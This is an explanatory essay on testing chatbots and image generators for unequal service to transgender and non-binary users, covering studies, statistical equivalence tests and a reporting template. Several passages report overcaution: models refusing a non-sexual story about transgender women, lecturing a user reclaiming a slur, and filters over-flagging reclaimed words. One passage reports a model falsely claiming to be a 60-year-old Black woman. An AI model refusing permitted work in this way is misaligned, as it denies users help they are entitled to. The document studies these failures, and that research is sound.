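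Adding up the passes would give a misleading score, because the email is usable but Robin might still wait months for an unnecessary diagnosis. A tester should decide in advance which faults make an answer fail outright. Misinformation and treating the identity as an illness are both among the workshops' priorities, so either would be a reasonable choice.

Some criteria also need tighter definitions. When Ungless and colleagues checked stories for "inspirational content", their annotators disagreed about whether another character had to be inspired or whether it was enough for the story to inspire the reader.

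### Condescension and stories of struggle

Readers outside these workshops have raised similar objections. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, 2025) interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men, and showed them stories that GPT-3.5 had written in February 2024. The stories were about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person" doing things like buying a car or applying for jobs.

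Several non-binary and transgender participants found the non-binary stories condescending or stereotyped. One summed up the tone as "I'm non-binary, but I'm as good as a man or a woman." Another objected to "turning the person into an object of struggle". Some of the women and men also thought the stories focused too much on identity, though two men saw nothing wrong with them.

The researchers also analysed 40 stories for each description. Misgendering came up as a challenge 13 times in the stories about non-binary people. But "resilience" appeared more often in stories about women (27 times) than in those about non-binary people (21), so that word alone is poor evidence of special treatment.

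The participants judged stories rather than help with their own requests, but a few also described their own experiences. One said that ChatGPT kept replacing their androgynous name with women's names, and another noticed a passive-aggressive tone after their non-binary identity came up. Although non-binary and transgender participants disliked the stories, they trusted the chatbot's performance more than women did.

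A larger test supports the complaint that models focus on struggle. Ungless and colleagues inserted 27 identity phrases into 36 creative-writing requests, for a total of 972 prompts. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers of five older models. GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and OLMo 2 7B focused on negative experiences of gender significantly more often when the character was transgender or non-binary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. GPT-3.5 was the only model that refused significantly more often for transgender characters (p = 0.007).

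The researchers call this a "toy example", and people checked only about 2% of the judge's labels. The researchers made 15 comparisons, covering three behaviours in five models. After a Holm correction, neither GPT-3.5's refusals nor OLMo's negative focus (p = 0.019) would remain significant, but the negative focus of the other three models would.

*Unequal Voices* (2025) also found that models brought up identity-related issues disproportionately often when writing about queer people. The difference was much smaller in recommendations, where the topics were similar for all groups. A tester therefore cannot assume that a fault found in stories will also appear in practical help.

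### Real questions and expert readers

In *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Llama questions that people had asked about transgender people on Quora, a question-and-answer website. They read the answers closely, drawing on their own knowledge of the transgender community. The test used 825 questions and took place in late 2023, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026).

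Most of the answers were supportive, even though most of the questions were hostile to transgender people. The models did well on simple questions, such as how to use they/them pronouns, and worse on complex ones, especially those about medical care. About 12% of answers were openly transphobic. In one of these, which had little to do with the question, the model claimed to be a 60-year-old Black woman.

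More often, the problem was subtle, such as outdated language in an otherwise friendly answer. Cisgender members of the team sometimes missed problems that transgender members noticed, and the transgender members did not always agree with one another. The measured rate of faults therefore depends on the raters as well as the model. Testers should report how often raters agree and show results separately for each group of raters.

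We can also learn little from these results about transgender users' own requests. Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, thinks many of the people asking on Quora are undecided about transgender issues. A transgender person asking how to tell a manager about their new name needs a different kind of answer.

### What small studies can establish

Interviews and close reading can reveal faults that nobody had thought to count and show why they matter to the person who receives the answer, but they cannot show how common those faults are. If 20% of transgender and non-binary users have encountered a problem, a random sample of nine such users would include at least one who has encountered it 87% of the time. If only 5% have encountered it, the chance falls to 37%, so the fact that nobody mentions a problem in nine interviews is weak evidence that it does not exist.

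Surveys can also mislead if many respondents have had no chance to see the problem. In Ungless and colleagues' survey, 13 of 110 people (12%) reported a negative experience with a language model on transgender or non-binary topics, and the researchers conclude that such experiences are relatively rare. But only 31 respondents had seen any model output on those topics. If those 31 include all 13 who reported a negative experience, the rate among them is 42%.

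Small samples can still reveal large differences. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Seven of the 21 transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 29 of the 40 other LGBTQ+ respondents. The gap is 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 59 by Newcombe's method, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the respondents came from a paid survey platform, and their feelings about chatbots do not measure the quality of the answers.

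The respondents' reasons for using or avoiding chatbots are useful for writing a standard. Some had nobody else to ask or could not afford a therapist. A transgender man taking testosterone wanted an overview of when certain bodily changes would happen, because online sources disagreed. An answer that only recommends a doctor or a supportive friend may not help people like these. Others avoided chatbots, and one transgender man who otherwise liked them would not mention his gender because he feared leaving a record.

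### When a filter flags the user's own words

Some people describe themselves with words that would be slurs if anyone else used them. A safety filter that reacts to the word alone will flag this use too. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 109 sentence templates taken from tweets by non-binary users. The researchers inserted eight words that are or have been slurs, and six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts were harmful. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the group the word refers to, and 82.4% if the writer did not.

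Five older systems did badly on posts by group members. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every post, that share would have been almost the same, at 15.5%. Telling GPT-3.5 who the writer was and giving it four worked examples raised the share to 31%. Llama 2, with the same help, had the highest share of any system, at 40%.

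Dorn and colleagues also report that the systems did worst, on their combined score, when the text made clear that the writer belonged to the group. That score depends heavily on how many posts are harmful, and their published figures imply that only 15 of these 464 posts were. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones, compared with about 80% of harmless posts by all group members. Clear signs of membership seem to have helped a little, though the error rate was still very high.

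The test probably overstates how often ordinary posts would be flagged, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify, one of the five systems, had already rated as highly toxic. The test also covered social media moderation, not chatbots.

A filter like this can still make a chatbot worse by blocking the user's message or the model's reply. Developers can also use it to remove text from the training data, which leaves the model with less information about the people who wrote that text. Small differences add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of one group's messages and 10% of another's, and each block is independent, the chance of at least one wrongly blocked message in a ten-message conversation is 18% for the first group and 65% for the second.

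A model can also respond badly even when no separate filter is involved. In a WildChat conversation that Ungless and colleagues found, a user who had taken oestrogen for six months said they did not mind a particular slur, but the model kept reminding them that it was derogatory. In the researchers' own trials, a model refused to write a non-sexual story about two transgender women because it was not supposed to produce sexually suggestive text.

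Of the 104 people who answered the survey's second part, 69 wanted the model to respond normally, repeating the slur where relevant, if the user was clearly reclaiming it. If the user's intention was unclear, only 27 wanted this and 65 favoured a refusal, so having no safeguards is not an obvious remedy. A test needs both situations, plus a version of each request with a neutral word in place of the slur to show whether the word itself causes the refusal.

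### Pictures of transgender and non-binary people

Image generators can fail in similar ways. An early study, *Stereotypes and Smut* by Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), found stereotyped pictures of people who are not cisgender. In a later paper, Ungless and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the generators gave a reductive picture of Two-Spirit people (an Indigenous North American identity) and that safety measures were too strict for transgender and non-binary identities. Some people consulted for the 2023 study nevertheless opposed any safeguards on such images.

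*Build for Everyone*, a 2026 report by the US LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, cites a 2024 *Wired* investigation which found that several systems, including OpenAI's video generator Sora, tended to show LGBTQ people as white and young, with purple hair. GLAAD acknowledges that its evidence on stereotypes comes largely from models of that period. These results cannot be used to estimate how often the image generators of late 2026 do the same.

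A tester could ask a current system for many pictures of "a non-binary person at work" and the same number of "a person at work". Raters would record apparent age, skin colour, clothing, sexualised poses and blocked requests. They should not score whether someone "looks non-binary", because that judgement would depend on stereotypes.

A test needs many pictures, because a single picture of a young person with purple hair is not a fault. If none of 20 pictures shows anyone over 50, the Wilson interval still allows a true share of up to 16%. If none of 100 does, the upper limit is 4%. The tester must also decide what mix would be acceptable, such as the age distribution of the real population. Ungless and colleagues leave that choice to the tester.

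A user who asks for a portrait of themselves needs an image that matches their description, so testers can score the result against that description. If a 60-year-old non-binary accountant describes their appearance and gets a picture of a 20-year-old, the result is wrong regardless of what the generator produces for other people.

### Who decides what a good answer is

Evaluators can score most of Robin's request without relying on any view about gender politics. Questions about public policy are harder to score because people disagree about whether a good answer should take a side.

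On 23 July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which argues that building ideological biases or social agendas into models can "distort the quality and accuracy of the output". According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), federal agencies should buy only language models developed under principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists "transgenderism" among the concepts the order objects to.

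That summary also overstates the order's reach by describing it as prohibiting models that promote these concepts. The order covers federal purchasing and, as Axios quotes it, recommends being "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Companies that want federal contracts could still change their public chatbots.

The case for neutrality is serious. A chatbot talks to millions of people, so any position it takes on a disputed question spreads much further than one person's opinion. Users who disagree with that position may also get worse service. One parent in WildChat asked whether it was prejudiced to keep their children away from "transgender ideology". The model replied that exposure could help children develop empathy, and the parent swore at it. Neutrality can also appeal to LGBTQ+ users. A lesbian in a rural, religious area told Hobbs and colleagues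 that she would rather discuss identifying as non-binary with an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than with people around her.

Scheuerman and colleagues argue that presenting all sides validates transphobia. DeVito told Northeastern University that chatbots give people the false impression that there are several sides when the science is settled, and cited high satisfaction with gender-affirming procedures. GLAAD's president writes that "neutrality is no longer an option". *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that no neutral position exists, so it is better to make a model's position visible, where people can contest it.

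How to judge an answer depends on whether the question is about facts or values. If the evidence on patient satisfaction is clear, an answer that calls it evenly disputed is inaccurate and also fails a standard of truth-seeking. But satisfaction rates cannot settle who should compete in women's sport, because that also depends on how people weigh inclusion against competitive fairness. Even if no wording is perfectly neutral, some answers represent opposing arguments more fairly than others.

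Transgender and non-binary people do not all want the same approach either. Ungless and colleagues asked their 104 respondents how a model should handle four disputed topics:

| Topic | Refuse | Both sides, endorse neither | Both sides, endorse the pro-transgender side | Pro-transgender side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using bathrooms that match one's gender identity | 4 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Competing in the matching sports category | 6 | 27 | 54 | 17 |
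| Gender-affirming medical care for under-18s | 6 | 23 | 48 | 27 |
| Whether growing numbers reflect awareness or a fad | 6 | 20 | 46 | 32 |

On every topic, a majority wanted the model to present both sides, but most of that majority also wanted it to endorse one. Between 19% and 26% preferred that it endorse neither. The survey sampled only the people these debates are about, and the general public might answer differently.

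Testers can keep this dispute from affecting the whole score by rating accuracy, usefulness and political stance separately. They can check factual claims against evidence and judge usefulness by what the user asked for. A debate about transgender rights in the reply to Robin would be poor service by either side's standard, because Robin asked for an email. For stance, testers can recruit panels with different views and publish each panel's ratings. If a transgender panel considers 30% of answers hostile and a politically mixed panel considers 18% of the same answers hostile, the 12-point difference comes from the raters, and readers can decide which panel's ratings suit their purpose.

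## Deciding whether a gap matters

The decision to act on a measured gap depends on three questions: whether the gap could be due to chance, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the user's gender identity caused it. A p-value is relevant only to the first, but readers often treat it as an answer to all three.

### Chance, size and cause

A real gap can be very small. Suppose a tester sends a million questions twice, once with each of two cues, and the model is 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of scores. A gap of 0.1 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer in a thousand, would have a p-value below 0.001. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe the same problem in hiring, where a small dataset can miss real discrimination and a very large one can reveal tiny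 biases that may not justify legal action.

Even a consistent difference in a counterfactual test may come from a rare word or an added personal detail rather than from gender identity, so testers need control cues. Among real users, a difference may come partly from the topics they raise, as the results of Neplenbroek and colleagues suggest.

The cause helps developers choose a remedy, but it doesn't determine whether the gap matters.

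### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the true gap is zero and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. It has five steps:

1. Fix the margin before seeing the data, for example 2 percentage points in either direction.
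2. Measure the gap and its standard error. Suppose the gap is −0.6 points, where a minus sign means worse service for the group of interest, and the standard error is 0.61.
3. Test whether the data rule out a gap of −2 or worse. The measured gap is 1.4 points above −2, which is 2.3 standard errors. If the true gap were −2, a result this favourable would occur about 1% of the time.
4. Test whether the data rule out a gap of +2 or more. The measured gap is 2.6 points below +2, or 4.3 standard errors, and the p-value is far below 0.001.
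5. Conclude that the two groups get equivalent service only if both p-values are below 0.05.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same result with less calculation. It extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −1.6 to +0.4. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, both tests succeed. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

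A tester who cares only about worse service for one group could skip step 4, but testing in both directions is the safer default because an advantage for non-binary users is a disadvantage for the comparison group. To claim equal service for several groups, the tester must show equivalence for each one.

### Four results against a 2-point margin

| 90% interval for the gap | Does it exclude zero? | Position relative to the margin | Conclusion |
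|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.2 | Yes | Entirely inside | A real gap, too small to matter |
| −1.6 to +0.4 | No | Entirely inside | Equivalent service |
| −8 to +2 | No | Extends far outside | Inconclusive |
| −6 to −2.1 | Yes | Entirely outside | A real gap, large enough to matter |

A report that gave only statistical significance would describe confidence intervals of −1.6 to +0.4 and −8 to +2 points both as "no significant difference". The narrow interval rules out a gap as large as the 2-point margin, but the wide one is compatible with an 8-point gap, and its midpoint, −3, is already worse than the margin. With the wide interval, the tester should collect more data before concluding anything about equal service.

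The same report would also label both −0.6 to −0.2 and −6 to −2.1 "significant", although the midpoint of the second range is about ten times that of the first.

Some results fall between these cases. An interval from −3 to −0.5 shows that the group gets worse service, but not whether the gap exceeds the margin. The bottom row of the table is also borderline. Its 95% interval would run from about −6.4 to −1.7, so a tester who wanted stronger evidence before publicly criticising a product would need more data.

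### Why small groups rarely yield a clear answer

Suppose a study includes 50 non-binary users, with one scored answer each, and a very large comparison group. With accuracy near 80%, the 90% interval is the measured gap plus or minus 9.3 points. Even if the two groups scored the same in the study, the true gap could be 9 points. A company that reported "no significant difference for non-binary users" on this basis would have almost no evidence of equal service.

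Even with a measured gap of zero, the study would need about 1,100 non-binary users for the confidence interval to fit inside a 2-point margin. If a company can claim equal service whenever it finds no significant gap, the easiest way to make the claim is to run a small study. An equivalence test removes this incentive because a small study cannot pass it.

Simulated tests can reach the necessary size much more easily. If both groups get the same questions, accuracy is 80% and the correlation between the groups' results is 0.8, a tester needs about 1,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero. That rises to about 4,000 when the true gap is 1 point, which is still inside the margin.

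### Choosing the margin

The 2-point margin in these examples is arbitrary. A real margin should start from how an error affects the person who receives it. A clumsy sentence wastes a few seconds, a wrong payroll formula may cost an employee a day's pay, and a missed emergency can be fatal.

The tester then considers how often a user encounters the error. For someone who asks 300 questions a month, a gap of 2 percentage points means six extra wrong answers a month, which may be tolerable if they are easy to spot. If users ask ten medical questions a year and the tester will accept at most one extra dangerous answer per 1,000 users per year, the margin is one in 10,000 answers, or 0.01 percentage points.

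A margin that small is almost impossible to test on ordinary questions. If dangerous errors occur in 0.1% of answers, showing equivalence would take about 1.7 million separate questions per group. The tester should instead write a smaller set of cases where an error could be dangerous, such as chest pain or a possible pregnancy, and set a margin for those.

The number of people affected also matters, but it should determine how quickly a gap is fixed, not the margin. Otherwise, a smaller group would have to put up with a larger gap simply for being small. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 0.33% are transgender or non-binary, the share in Canada's census. If those 330,000 people each ask 300 questions a month, a 2-point gap would give them about two million extra wrong answers a month, which is a good reason to fix the problem quickly.

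*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists four considerations for deciding which systems regulators should cover: how severe the harm is, whether people chose to be exposed, how widely the system is used, and who bears the harm. The paper does not propose them for setting margins, but they are useful for that too. For example, an employee whose company provides only one chatbot cannot switch to another, which is a reason for a stricter margin than for an app that people can easily replace.

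A tester can also compare the gap with how much scores vary when the gender in the prompts stays the same. To measure that variation, the tester can run the "he/him" prompts twice, or reword them, and compare the results. If rewording alone shifts accuracy by 3 points, a 2-point gap measured with a single wording could easily come from the wording, so the tester should average over many wordings.

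This comparison helps show whether a gap is real but is a poor guide to whether it matters. Random variation affects everyone and mostly cancels out over many requests, while a persistent 2-point gap affects the same people each time. Users can also reword a request, but they should not have to hide their gender to get a good answer.

Testers should publish their chosen margin, with a date and a reason, before running the test. Otherwise, a developer who finds a 4-point gap could decide that only gaps above 5 points matter. Publishing the full interval lets readers apply a stricter margin if they prefer one.

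### Whether tiny average gaps are harmless

A developer might argue that nobody would notice a gap of 0.4 percentage points, the midpoint of the first interval in the table, because it amounts to one extra error in 250 answers. Trying to close such gaps takes time that could go into reducing errors that affect everyone, and a large enough test will find a tiny gap between almost any two groups.

A small average gap can hide a severe problem. A 0.4-point gap could mean slightly worse answers on every request, or equal service on 99% of requests and a 40-point gap on the other 1%, perhaps the questions about hormone treatment. Testers can check for this by reporting results for each kind of request and keeping a separate count of dangerous errors. Even if 300 answers contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

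Small gaps also add up. For someone who asks 300 questions a month, a gap of 0.4 percentage points means about 14 extra wrong answers a year. Raman and colleagues note that many products use the same underlying model, so the same person may face the same disadvantage when looking for work, a course or a home. They add that people may not realise a widespread harm has affected them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one has been harmed.

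How much this accumulation matters depends on the error. Fourteen extra typing mistakes a year are still trivial, unlike fourteen undetected payroll errors. If a tester already accounted for frequency when setting the margin, adding up the errors would count the same harm twice. The hidden-failure reply is harder to answer, because no margin on the overall average can rule out a large gap in a rare kind of request. An overall gap of 0.4 points is therefore safe to ignore only if the gaps for serious kinds of request also fall within their own, stricter margins.

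### Why the four-fifths rule does not fit

Testers looking for an existing margin may come across the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from two groups. In Raghavan and Kim's example, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants succeed. The ratio is 0.74, which is below 0.8 and so counts as a sign that the selection method puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.

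Four federal agencies set out the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help them decide which hiring practices to scrutinise, not to define discrimination in law. The guidelines allowed a difference smaller than the rule's threshold to count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one not to count if the sample was small. Courts have generally refused to treat the rule as decisive. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises AI researchers for taking this one part of discrimination law out of context and applying it elsewhere.

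The rule is also a poor measure of chatbot quality. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, although its rates differ by half a percentage point, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a difference of 17 points. A chatbot that was 90% accurate for one group and 73% accurate for another would also pass, although the second group would get wrong answers 2.7 times as often.

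The ratio doesn't depend on sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio, 0.67, as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. Raghavan and Kim consider the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, but a chi-squared test on that firm's numbers still gives a p-value of about 0.10.

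Hiring also has a yes-or-no outcome, while a chatbot's answer can be accurate but rude, or polite but incomplete. Raghavan and Kim conclude that tests of selection rates are ill-suited to systems that generate text. They also warn that developers who use such a test as a target can adjust a model until it passes without finding out why the disparity arose.

The rule's official standing has also weakened. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects. The federal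 employment regulator plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a November 2026 target for final action.

### When the right answer differs between groups

A margin makes sense only if the tester has defined good service correctly. For many requests the right answer is the same for everyone, but for some it isn't. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a US clothing shop that bans headwear at work. The shop may refuse to let a job candidate wear a baseball cap but must normally accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

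One study reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a top score on 32 of them while ignoring all differences between groups. The study also introduced eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where the groups differ. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing would give one third on both.

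Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also added instructions to be unbiased, which lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but with these instructions they answered that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged distinctions led models to draw them where they should not.

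Four of the eight benchmarks test facts, and the other four depend on values, such as whether employers should make special efforts to recruit from certain groups. People who reject those values can use the factual benchmarks alone, and Wang and colleagues advise against averaging all eight. Their work supports the principle, but it can't show how often current models make this kind of mistake with transgender users, because it gives no separate results for gender and doesn't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently.

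In a quality-of-service test, testers should write the answer key before comparing groups. For the transgender man with abdominal pain, the key would include considering pregnancy. Testers then mark each answer against the correct advice for that patient and apply the margin to the share of correct answers. Applying the margin to the similarity of the answers would penalise the model for correctly giving different patients different advice.

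### Equal scores through worse service

A developer can close a gap by helping the group that gets worse answers, or by giving everyone else worse answers too. Suppose a chatbot has 90% accuracy for users of "he" and 84% for users of "xe", and its developer is considering three new versions:

| Version | he | xe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| New version A | 84% | 84% | 0 |
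| New version B | 95% | 87% | −8 |
| New version C | 90% | 89% | −1 |

Version A has the smallest gap, but it makes the chatbot worse for users of "he" and no better for users of "xe". Something similar could happen if a developer responded to uneven legal advice by making the chatbot refuse all legal questions. Version B improves service for both groups, but its gap exceeds a 2-point margin by more than the current version's does. Version C stays within the margin and leaves nobody worse off.

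A minimum score might not catch the problem with A, since 84% clears a minimum of 80%. The tester also needs to compare each group's score with its score on the previous version. Whether to release B is a harder choice. Someone who prioritizes equality might hold it back until the gap narrows, but users of "xe" would then go without a 3-point improvement. If the developer releases B, they should publish the wider gap and keep working to narrow it.

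A gap can also be judged against what would happen without the chatbot. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) notes that people may disagree about the right baseline when a possible harm is a disparity between groups. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore concentrates on examples where people are worse off than they would have been with no AI system. This can happen when a group gets poorer answers but trusts them as much as other groups trust theirs. People who use "xe" and get correct answers 84% of the time may still be better off with the chatbot than without it, but not if a wrong answer stops them from seeing a doctor.

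### What official guidance asks for

Microsoft comes closest to requiring a margin. The quality-of-service goal in its Responsible AI Standard (version 2, 2022) is for its AI systems to provide "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". The goal applies where Microsoft could remedy a difference by building the system differently. For each metric, teams must document "any target minimum performance level for all groups" and "the target maximum (absolute or relative) performance difference between groups".

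Taken literally, the word "any" in Microsoft's requirement makes a minimum performance level optional, but teams must set a maximum difference between groups for every metric. Microsoft doesn't give a number for either. Teams can also choose between an absolute and a relative difference, and that choice can change which of two chatbots looks fairer.

Teams must then test the system against their targets and try to improve it for any group where it misses them. Microsoft acknowledges that it is seldom clear how to make the trade-offs involved. Teams must also document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining differences, such as background noise in speech recognition. But a factor that explains a gap does not necessarily justify it. For example, if non-binary users get worse answers because a chatbot is weak on topics they often raise, the developer can still improve it on those topics.

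Finally, Microsoft requires teams to tell customers which groups may fall below the minimum and which differences may exceed the maximum. In Microsoft's impact assessment template (2022), teams name the groups at risk for each intended use and explain how the system might affect them, but the template also gives no numbers.

The voluntary NIST profile recommends measuring performance, including quality of service, across demographic groups and subgroups. Its suggested methods include field tests with people from those groups, counterfactual prompts, and metrics that organisations develop with experts and affected communities. It reserves general fairness metrics, such as equal selection rates, for processes with categorical or numeric outcomes. The recommendation sets no maximum gap, and organisations apply the profile according to their own tolerance for risk.

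Raman and colleagues argue that nobody can set a single threshold for a general-purpose model, because the same gap may be harmless in one use and serious in another. They reject requirements such as an 80% ratio between groups and instead propose duties to gather and disclose information. These duties fall on organisations that make a model available to others (providers) and those that build it into products (deployers), including companies such as OpenAI that do both.

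They want providers to fund research into how decisions during development affect fairness later, and to disclose which companies use their models and for what. Deployers should disclose what they know about their users' demographic groups, how the product stores and uses personal information, and what people use it for. They should also evaluate the product before and after release, with real and synthetic data, and support evaluations by both outsiders and their own staff.

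Raman and colleagues warn that collecting data on gender identity could expose queer users to surveillance. They suggest collecting as little as possible, keeping it separate from other records and reserving it for auditors and public agencies.

None of these documents sets a numerical threshold for an acceptable gap. That is defensible, since a sensible margin for dangerous medical errors would be much too strict for formatting mistakes. But a company could therefore follow every procedure, find a 10-point gap and declare it acceptable. Outsiders can challenge that judgement only if the company publishes its margin and the reason for it.

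### A reporting template

A report can fit all the necessary information on one page. The entries in this example are invented:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the chatbot, public app, memory on, 1 to 5 December 2026 |
| Tasks | 1,500 spreadsheet tasks, the same for every cue, with one answer to each |
| Cues | "My pronouns are he/him", "they/them" or "xe/xem", in three wordings |
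| Control cue | "My locker codes are vo/vom", in three matching wordings |
| Scoring | The tester runs each formula; refusals count as wrong answers |
| Margin and reason | 2 points, fixed on 20 November 2026; equals 6 extra wrong answers in 300 |
| Score for each cue | he 80.0%, they 79.4%, xe 75.9%, control 76.3% |
| Gap with 90% interval | they minus he: −0.6 (−1.7 to +0.5); xe minus he: −4.1 (−5.2 to −3.0) |
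| Severe errors | No formula overwrote the user's data in 1,500 answers per cue; the true rate could be up to about 0.2% |
| Verdict | they: equivalent service; xe: a gap large enough to matter |
| Likely cause | xe minus control: −0.4 (−1.5 to +0.7), so rare words probably account for most of the gap |
| Change since last version | he +1.0, they +1.2, xe +0.3 points |
| Not tested | Users who never state their pronouns; transgender users who use he or she; languages other than English |
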